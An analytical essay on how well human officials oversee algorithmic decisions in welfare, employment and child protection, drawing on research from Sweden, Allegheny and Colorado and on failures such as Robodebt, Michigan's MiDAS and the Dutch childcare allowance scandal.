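An official who lets an error through may not have known enough to spot it. She may also have had five minutes for the case, an incomplete file, no power to change the result, or a manager who counts overrides.

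Sztandar-Sztanderska argued in *How Context Matters* (*Journal of European Social Policy*, 2025) that researchers had concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected their working conditions. She studied an algorithm that Polish employment offices used to sort unemployed people. Staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the algorithm scored every answer from 0 to 8. According to GISWatch, an annual report on technology and rights, the total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska identified four groups of factors that shape how staff oversee such a system: policy, organisational, professional and technological. A government that responds to poor oversight by training staff is mainly addressing the professional factors.

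Time matters because checking a machine's recommendation takes longer than agreeing with it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline, cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance on software, while having to answer to other people reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

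Agencies often try to give reviewers better information by adding explanations to the software's output. Selten and his colleagues tested this by telling some officers, for example, that the AI had chosen a location because robbers often flee by motorway. The explanations had no detectable effect on trust, which is unsurprising if the officers already knew how robbers flee. A reviewer can learn from an explanation how the software used its data, but she may need a fact that was never in the data. In Ada's case, a phone call would help more than an explanation of how the software weighed her attendance record.

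After Australia's aged-care assessors lost the authority to override the algorithm, training them to spot its errors would not have let them correct the result.

Incentives can discourage overrides as effectively as a formal ban. An official who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the software, but one who rejects a right recommendation has to answer for it alone. Even requiring reasons for an override makes agreement the quicker choice, though it also gives the agency a record of why officials disagree. An agency could keep this record and remove the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed.

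An agency could find out which of these conditions its reviewers lack by slipping decisions it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, then changing one condition at a time.

| What may be missing | What the agency could change or compare |
|---|---|
| Skill | Give the same cases to more experienced staff |
| Time | Halve the number of cases per day |
| Information | Let reviewers see the original documents and phone the claimant |
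| Authority | Compare the errors reviewers noticed with the decisions that changed |
| Incentive | Stop counting overrides, or check accepted decisions as closely as rejected ones |

It would need to include decisions that it knows to be right as well. Otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

### Overrides that make decisions worse

Sweden's public employment service provides some of the best evidence on whether officials improve on an algorithm in real cases. Its algorithm predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work. It recommends coaching, training or similar programmes for people at high risk of long-term unemployment, and independent job search for the rest. A caseworker makes the decision and must record a reason for not following a recommendation.

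Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed these decisions using records from 2022. Jobseekers choose a time for their first meeting, and the service then assigns a caseworker more or less at random. This means caseworkers see similar people on average, so differences in results probably come from the caseworkers' choices.

A caseworker who is good at identifying who needs help should leave mainly people with good prospects to search alone. Rambjer estimates that the share of people left to search alone who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure. Jobseekers whose caseworkers overrode the algorithm more often were also less likely to be employed later.

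Poor prediction was only part of the reason. People whose caseworkers cited good prospects as the reason for overriding the algorithm did find work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer infers that caseworkers often had aims other than helping those at the highest risk. For instance, the algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers shifted places towards people born in Sweden. Employment fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants, so the shift did not help even the group it favoured.

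The Swedish system gave caseworkers little chance to develop or use expertise. They met jobseekers remotely, and no jobseeker had a personal caseworker. Local offices took over jobseekers who entered programmes, so the original caseworker probably seldom learned how a decision turned out. A Danish caseworker who has known a client for months may have more to add to an algorithm's prediction. But many agencies work more like Sweden's, so the reviewers of a new system are likely to work under similar conditions.

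Studies in other fields have found mixed results. Rambjer, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations made less accurate predictions on average. Agarwal and colleagues found settings in which people and algorithms did better separately than together, but Grimon and Mills (2025) found that collaboration improved outcomes in social services.

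An override that lowers accuracy can still be worth keeping, because an agency can learn from a pattern of overrides. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches only 30% of its errors. Over 50,000 cases, she adds about 200 errors overall. Suppose one programming fault causes 1,000 of the machine's errors, and she reports it after the first 5,000 cases. If the agency fixes the fault, her report prevents about 900 errors, far more than the 200 she adds. If nobody reads her reports, the agency is left with the added errors and no benefit from her review.

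If the agency investigated her objections, it could get the same benefit without letting her change individual decisions, but that would not help the claimant whose decision is wrong today.

### Policies that require a human

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means or give people rights against such decisions. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that reviewers understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the competence and authority to disagree.

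Ten of the documents that emphasise discretion concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families. The tools' developers and users pointed to the human decision-maker when critics said the scores could be wrong. Northpointe, which developed a widely used tool for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool could be wrong and said staff should use their judgment to override it.

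Green objects that these policies rely on an ability most reviewers don't have. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions overrode their algorithms, but often to detain people the algorithms had recommended for release. An agency can also easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "accept". Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors blame junior staff for a bad system.

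The Dutch experiments don't contradict Green, even though hardly anyone in them followed the algorithm blindly, because he objects to bad overrides as much as to missing ones. The trial in Los Angeles found many of both, and the Swedish results also support him.

Green's claim that the vast majority of research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably is hard to apply to any particular office. Some of that research tested members of the public, who had no relevant expertise. Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Reviewers who fail when they have little time and information may succeed when they have more, so the evidence gives better support for the claim that legally requiring a human reviewer is not enough than for the claim that no human could do the job. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their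 form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

### When the machine outperforms the professional

The formula makes oversight harder as AI improves, and AI has improved greatly. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

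Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) pointed out that the physicians were generalists. Park Jeong-min (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, put the number of difficult cases at 304 and noted an objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stressed that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

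Those limits don't account for such a large gap. An agency can no longer assume that an experienced person decides better than software, even in work once regarded as the height of professional judgment. But the study compared AI alone with doctors alone, and did not test how well doctors review the AI's diagnoses. A physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed would lower accuracy on the hard cases from 83% to 36%. She might still catch some of the 17% that the AI got wrong by noticing that a diagnosis doesn't account for a symptom, which is often easier than finding the right diagnosis herself.

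Parts of benefit decisions resemble these diagnoses in having a right answer that an expert can verify. An expert can check, for example, whether an official converted weekly wages into monthly income correctly or overlooked a deduction in the rules. AI may well do such work better than most officials, in which case having a tired clerk recheck every calculation could add errors. An agency would do better to check a sample carefully and concentrate its reviewers on the cases most likely to be wrong.

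The simulation gave MAI-DxO the information it requested, drawn from a published case history. A person's answers are less dependable, since a claimant may be too ashamed to mention a debt. AI systems may prove good at noticing such omissions too, but an agency would have to test them on real interviews.

Some decisions have no agreed answer to test against. Experienced officials may disagree about whether an 84-year-old should get level 5 or level 6 support, or whether confusing two appointments is a good enough excuse. When they disagree, e, h and f have no definite values.

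The Swedish caseworkers faced a dispute of this kind. The government wanted its programmes to help those at the greatest risk of unemployment and also to raise employment as much as possible. These aims can conflict, because the person most in need is not always the person training would help most. Caseworkers who served the neediest less well than the algorithm got better employment results among the people they sent to programmes. They were making errors if the aim was to help those at greatest risk, but some of their choices may have been right if the aim was to raise employment. The employment service could not decide which aim to prefer by predicting more accurately who will find work.

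## Risk scores in child protection

In the United States, when someone reports a family to a child protection hotline, staff decide whether to send an investigator. They risk frightening a family with a needless investigation or leaving a child in danger by not sending anyone. Some agencies show staff a computer-generated risk score to help them decide, and researchers have studied these decisions unusually closely. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive tools in child welfare, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The think tank FREOPP notes that the federal Administration for Children and Families published a brief in 2026 on the opportunities these tools offer.

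### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The tool takes its data directly from county records, whereas Queensland's workers had to fill in forms to get a score. The first version used data on the family's demographics, past child welfare cases, criminal history, public mental health care and use of public assistance.

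That version contained two statistical models. One estimated how likely it was that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

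Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how staff used the tool. A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. The screener runs the tool only after making this recommendation, and a supervisor then makes the final decision with the recommendation and the score. A foster care score of 18 or more makes an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor can override this by documenting a reason. Supervisors did so for 21% of the children the tool flagged. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse whatever the score, so the tool mainly affects reports of neglect and similar concerns.

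### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, a fault corrupted some of the scores. Database queries wrongly returned zero for some inputs, so the model could score a parent with a long child welfare history as if they had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and most of the wrong ones were too low. The county later worked out what the tool should have displayed. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used these corrected scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

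Staff mostly had not followed the mistaken scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. For children who should have had a mandatory flag, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

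Staff were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged cases.

Screeners who never looked at the score might have produced much the same pattern, because families with wrongly low scores had more serious records, which staff could read for themselves. Staff did pay some attention to the tool, since after its launch they investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. But they may have avoided the errors because they were used to reading the file, without suspecting that a score was wrong.

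The call screeners did not know about the fault. The tool displayed a score without its inputs, so a screener who saw a 6 for a family with a long history could have assumed that the tool gave history little weight. Staff corrected many individual decisions, but they apparently lacked the information to show that the system was faulty.

This kind of error was relatively easy to correct because the right facts were still in the county's database. If the records themselves had been wrong, staff would have had nowhere to look up the facts. The study also treats the corrected score as the standard, so it can't show whether staff noticed when a correctly calculated score was a bad guide to a child's safety.

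### Staff who started after the tool

De-Arteaga and her colleagues warned that these screeners had learned to interpret the records before the tool existed, so newcomers might not do as well. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for a difference. (The study of racial disparities is by Hao-Fei Cheng.) They compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 referrals (reports to the hotline) both before and after the launch, with 16 junior screeners who started later and 49 temporary staff.

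Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than senior screeners' decisions did. Senior screeners were more likely to recommend an investigation at any given score, even after Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the allegations and other recorded features of the case. But the researchers found no evidence that junior screeners were worse at compensating for scores that were wrong.

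That is the most direct evidence available on whether people trained only with a tool can still catch its errors, and it is mildly encouraging. But it comes from a small group, and the data on wrong scores end in July 2018, less than two years after the launch. The newcomers also worked beside people who had done the job without a score and could ask them for advice. If Bainbridge's account of automation is right, oversight will still seem to work at this stage and will weaken when the experienced staff leave. No one seems to have studied an office where all of those staff have left.

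Cheng and Chouldechova also did not measure whether the screeners' decisions were good. If senior screeners were investigating too many families, the newcomers may have made better decisions by following the score.

### Race and the meaning of a correct decision

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had used the tool's scores alone to decide which children to investigate. They assumed the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more, the range the tool labels "high risk", and compared the result with what staff actually did.

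| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The racial gap would have been more than twice as large if the score alone had decided, with a cut-off of 15. The county never proposed to automate the decision, however, and that cut-off produces a larger gap than almost any other the researchers tried. Still, staff had a smaller gap than the score alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the work on updated county data and still concluded that workers had reduced the disparity.

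The researchers watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to find out how this happened. One worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to the research group's summary, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). A model that counts old convictions will raise the scores of groups that the police and courts have treated more harshly, so a worker who discounts those convictions will narrow the gap even without thinking about race.

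*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* calls it ironic that a tool meant to improve decisions left call screeners to repair its bias. That objection is fair if the tool only created a disparity for staff to remove. But Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a study accepted for publication in May 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. Their analysis also suggests that children in both groups were better off. Both accounts could be true, since staff may correct some of the tool's biases while the tool corrects some of theirs. The first two rows of the table are weak evidence either way, because they show investigation rates rising by about ten points for both groups, while De-Arteaga and her colleagues, using differently prepared data, found that the overall rate hardly changed.

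A smaller gap is an improvement only if staff were right to disagree with the tool. Staff could also have narrowed it by leaving Black children in danger, or by investigating white families for no good reason. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy. They counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The tool predicted the outcomes it was built to predict better than staff did.

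There are good reasons to doubt this measure. Suppose an investigator visits a struggling mother, arranges childcare and treatment for her depression, and the county never hears about the family again. The visit may have prevented a removal, but it counts as a mistake because no removal or repeat report followed. Removals and repeat reports also depend on decisions by officials, teachers and neighbours, which may have the same biases as the data the model learned from.

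The score also predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, while staff had to decide whether the current call needed a response. A child whose family has a long history may be quite likely to enter care even if today's caller is only complaining about a dirty school uniform, so a screener could be right to do nothing even when the score was accurate. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that how much workers relied on the tool was affected by their awareness of this mismatch, their knowledge of circumstances the model did not capture, their beliefs about its abilities compared with their own, and pressure from the organisation.

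A weakness of this defence of staff is that no evidence could show they were wrong if every disagreement can be put down to different aims. Testing their judgment requires an outcome that staff care about and that the agency doesn't decide.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's removal from home within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

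The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to about 2% more, so the injury result alone could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group (p = 0.046).

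Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They also didn't investigate more children overall. They chose different children, and seem to have chosen better:

- Children whom they decided not to investigate had fewer harmful hospital visits afterwards than the corresponding children in the group without scores.
- Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without scores.
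- Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams left alone, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could.

Grimon and Mills think the score changed what teams paid attention to. Without it, someone had to piece together years of records while the others waited. The score summarized the family's past, so the team could concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score mentioned siblings or custody somewhat more often in their notes and, for children with more history, used more words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

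Suppose two children score 17. The county investigated earlier reports about the first child's family last year, and the new caller repeats an old complaint. The second child's mother has a new partner, and a nurse has seen a bruise. Another visit may achieve little for the first child and a great deal for the second. The score predicts a child's risk, but the team has to decide where a visit would reduce that risk. Sweden's employment service had the same problem with its jobseekers.

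The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers acknowledge that any number on the screen might have reminded teams to think about history. They also could not test the algorithm deciding alone, because the law requires some investigations whatever the score. They simulated this instead, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score appeared to do slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was within the margin of error.

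There are other reasons for caution. The researchers clarified the hospital outcomes in their plan on the AEA RCT Registry in September 2022, six months after the trial ended, though they said they had only just received the codebooks. They had not specified the combined index in advance. They found no detectable change in repeat reports or removals. They have also corrected two errors in earlier drafts. One made the evidence on disparities between groups look much stronger than it was, and the other involved 544 children whose teams had never consulted the tool. The trial included only 170 Black children, too few to settle whether scores reduce racial disparities.

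Even so, this is the best evidence that staff with discretion can do better with a score than without one. It doesn't show that they can spot a wrong score, because nobody gave them wrong ones.

### What teams say when they see a score

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports and could see a score for some of them.

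When a score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a high or low score conflicted with their view, they usually looked for a reason why the tool was wrong. The researchers found only two reports where a score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a 16, they reconsidered some cuts that nobody could explain. In the other, the team alerted the colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the child because of a score of 20. Across the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly associated.

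Many of their reasons for disagreeing were sensible. They pointed out that the tool knew nothing about the new allegation or about recent events such as a divorce. In one case, the new report concerned a step-parent, but they thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. But they also attributed scores to parents' criminal records, which this tool didn't use, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. A team that can always find a flaw in an unwelcome score will reject the tool's good advice as well as its errors. In the review formula, both h and f will be high.

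The transcripts can't show which disagreements were justified, because the researchers did not follow the children afterwards. The transcripts also come from one county, at an early stage, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them.

These results seem to conflict with the trial, where access to a score improved decisions. The order of events may explain the difference. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach an initial assessment before looking at the score, so by then they had a position to defend. In the trial, someone read the allegation aloud, the team looked at the score, and then they discussed the case. Seeing a score early can direct attention to the right questions, but a wrong score can also mislead. Allegheny's screeners made a recommendation before they ran the tool, which may have helped protect them from its faulty scores. The researchers did not test the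 effect of the order in any of these places, but a county could do so cheaply by varying it at random.

In all three counties, staff also had information that the score left out, either from the caller or from records they could read themselves. Grimon and Mills suggest that this may have been essential to the success of their trial, and that giving an algorithm more data is not always better when people make the final decision.

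Agencies may find that advice hard to follow. The older models could not use a caller's description of a bruise, but a language model can read it, compare it with the family's file and flag that the mother's partner is new. Its assessments would probably be more accurate than a score based on history alone. But staff would then have less additional information with which to correct it, and the results from Allegheny and Colorado might no longer apply. Eiermann and colleagues say researchers still need to study tools that read such descriptions.

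## Welfare systems that went wrong, and who noticed

Allegheny's screeners could compensate for a wrong score because they read the family's file themselves and a supervisor still made the decision. Other agencies removed people from the decision or left them no power to change the result. Six such systems led to court rulings, audits or public apologies, so there is a record of who noticed the error early and what happened to their warnings.

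### Australia's Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers could report earnings to the tax office as a single total for the year. For some years the Department of Human Services compared the tax records with what people had declared and picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

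Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, replaced this inquiry with income averaging. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights it covered. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully declares no income while on benefit. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the software counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight (an invented rule), she appears to owe A$2,600 when she owes nothing, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

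According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme's origins, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken compliance officers 43 years at their old pace. The government expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on people using a website instead of talking to staff.

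Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters. People had to disprove the debt, sometimes with five-year-old payslips, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases.

Government lawyers saw the problem before the scheme existed. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. The department repeatedly raised its concerns in January and February 2015, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. A brief signed by the social services minister still mentioned a possible change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention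 averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

Frontline staff also saw what was going wrong, and in early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department to explain it. The appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, yet the scheme continued. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates the heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016.

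The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, while facing a Federal Court case that it later conceded. By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, and that a 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion.

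### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency automated a more serious judgment, whether a claimant had committed fraud. Claiming too much is fraud only if the claimant lied, rather than, say, misread a form. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire. If a claimant didn't answer in time, the software could find them guilty of fraud.

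The agency was short of money when it bought MiDAS. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, MiDAS made fraud findings without a human check, in cases dating back to 2007. Government Technology reports that the agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people in this period.

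MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). About 28,000 other findings had involved a person at some stage. The agency was still reviewing those in 2017, and by May it had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

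The two groups must have started with different mixes of cases, so comparing them doesn't show that human involvement halved the error rate. If staff had begun with a pool that was 93% wrong and kept every true case of fraud, the 28,000 findings would have come from about 210,000 flagged cases, roughly four times as many as the system flagged. Staff may have caught many errors, but they still accused thousands of innocent people, which fits the doubts about policies that merely require a human somewhere in the process.

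The people MiDAS accused were the first to know it was wrong, because they knew whether they had lied. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Local reporters covered their stories, and in autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes a spring 2016 audit that found the agency also needed to explain its accusations better. The victims waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

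Meanwhile, the agency's remaining staff were busy with other work. In September 2014, consultants at CSG found that tasks left over from the old computer system took up a third of the agency's workload, partly because the transferred data were hard to work with. These cases needed experienced people, while MiDAS was generating accusations from some of the same old records.

### Arkansas nurses and the hours of care

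Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016 the state's nurses assessed each person and used their judgment to decide how many hours of help to award, up to 48 a week for some people and 56 for others. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services merged its programmes and replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm.

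The algorithm sorted people into "resource utilization groups" by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that most groups got less than 40 hours of care a week, and that people who met special criteria, such as needing a machine to breathe, got more. Assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong, as with Australia's aged-care tool a decade later.

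People in the programme noticed at once because they lost hours of help. Those who sued alleged that the switch had cut their care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average covers only the plaintiffs, while the programme served about 8,800 people. The litigation also revealed that the software had not counted cerebral palsy properly, which mostly lowered people's hours.

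A judge stopped the algorithm in May 2018. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* explains that the public notice of the new rule had not described the nature and significance of the change, so the court barred the method until the state had adopted the rule properly. The court did not decide how many hours anyone needed. A week later the judge ordered the department a second time to stop, and told it to explain why it was not in contempt of court, as Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported.

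The federal agency that pays part of the cost rejected the obvious remedy, which was to let the nurses decide again. In an email filed in court and quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal official wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The department said this confirmed its view.

The state then got legislators to approve an emergency rule. Its highest court later overturned a contempt finding, but Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. He wrote that the department seemed to have got round the ban by going to the legislature, and that it had not indicated that it had asked the federal agency about other ways of allocating hours.

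The nurses had assessed disabled people without the algorithm until 2016, so most of them presumably still knew how to do it two years later. But nobody has published a comparison showing that those earlier awards matched people's needs, and a federal official could reasonably worry that two nurses would give the same person different numbers of hours.

### A legal warning in the Dutch tax authority

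The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount later. For years it treated the entitlement as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 and could not document the last €200 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a note by the staff of the Dutch parliament, says that since 2006 the authority's officials had also habitually stopped the allowance on suspicion before asking the parents for information. They often mishandled the parents' replies. In the meantime most of these parents could not use childcare, so some presumably could not work either.

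In the case known as CAF-11, anti-fraud officials suspected one childminding agency and stopped payments to the parents who used it. They applied a rule to all of the agency's customers instead of judging each parent individually. In the wider scandal, software helped choose whom the authority checked, but in CAF-11 people made the damaging decisions.

In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in this case, but the authority already knew of the problem. In March the Council of State had ruled that the authority had not followed the law when it stopped payments. A few days later Sandra Palmen, the legal coordinator for allowances, wrote a memo sharply criticising the authority's conduct and advising it to compensate the parents. She had the expertise, her manager had asked her to look for improvements, and the court's ruling supported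 her.

Managers discussed the memo and set it aside. That same month, the allowances department rejected Palmen's proposal to end the CAF-11 case, according to a later email quoted in PwC's government-commissioned investigation, *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021). The Belastingdienst, the tax authority, has since conceded in a letter to parliament that it took much too long to give critical signals from staff the attention they deserved.

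Parliament waited more than three and a half years to read Palmen's memo. Palmen wrote it on 13 March 2017, and members received part of it on 20 October 2020 and the rest on 4 December, according to the government letter *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021). The Ministerie van Financiën's *Antwoorden op vragen van het lid Leijten* (2021) discusses messages in capital letters in which someone in the administration had advised colleagues not to archive the memo.

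By then journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament had forced the authority to admit that it had wronged tens of thousands of parents, and in January 2021 the government resigned. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for putting things right. In September 2025 officials wrote an internal memo warning that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents from their files. The memo never reached her, according to de Kruif's *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*.

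### Denmark tries to rebuild debt collection

In Denmark, the main harm from automation was debt that the state could no longer collect. The tax administration, SKAT, collects unpaid taxes, fines and kindergarten bills for the whole public sector. A collector has to know whether a debt is correct, whether it is too old to enforce, and how much the debtor can pay. SKAT planned to build these judgments into a system called EFI (short for "one common collection system") and launched the first part in September 2013.

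The government had counted on the savings in advance. SKAT's workforce shrank by more than a third in the ten years after 2005. According to a report to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, SKAT struggled to achieve its planned efficiencies partly because they depended on EFI and another system that it later closed. It is less clear how deep the early cuts to debt collection were. The tax minister told Folketinget that delays to EFI had prevented the planned efficiencies, which suggests that SKAT kept some collectors longer than it had intended. The staff union, DTS, described overtime, stress and dismissals among those who remained.

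Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office, noticed problems quickly. Its *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014) found that arrears were rising, that nobody was certain of the total, and that EFI had caused significant problems in its first months. In 2014 alone, debts worth about 1.3 billion kroner accidentally became too old to collect. DKNYT's *85 mio. kr. kommunal gæld forældet* breaks this down into almost 900 million in taxes, just under 300 million in other debts to the state, such as fines, and 85 million owed to local councils.

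In 2015 SKAT discovered that it had also been collecting money unlawfully. It suspended all automatic collection that September and scrapped the system. The tax ministry sued the supplier, KMD, for 692 million kroner, and KMD later agreed to a settlement worth 200 million, as DKNYT's *KMD betaler 200 mio. kr. for det problemramte EFI-system* reported.

Denmark then tried to rebuild its debt-collection staff, and by the end of May 2017 SKAT had assigned 1,027 people to the work, according to a follow-up by Rigsrevisionen. Staff checked some debts by hand, and a software filter that the government's lawyers helped develop checked others. The auditors closed their inquiry into EFI at that point because SKAT had never solved the system's problems and was shutting it down.

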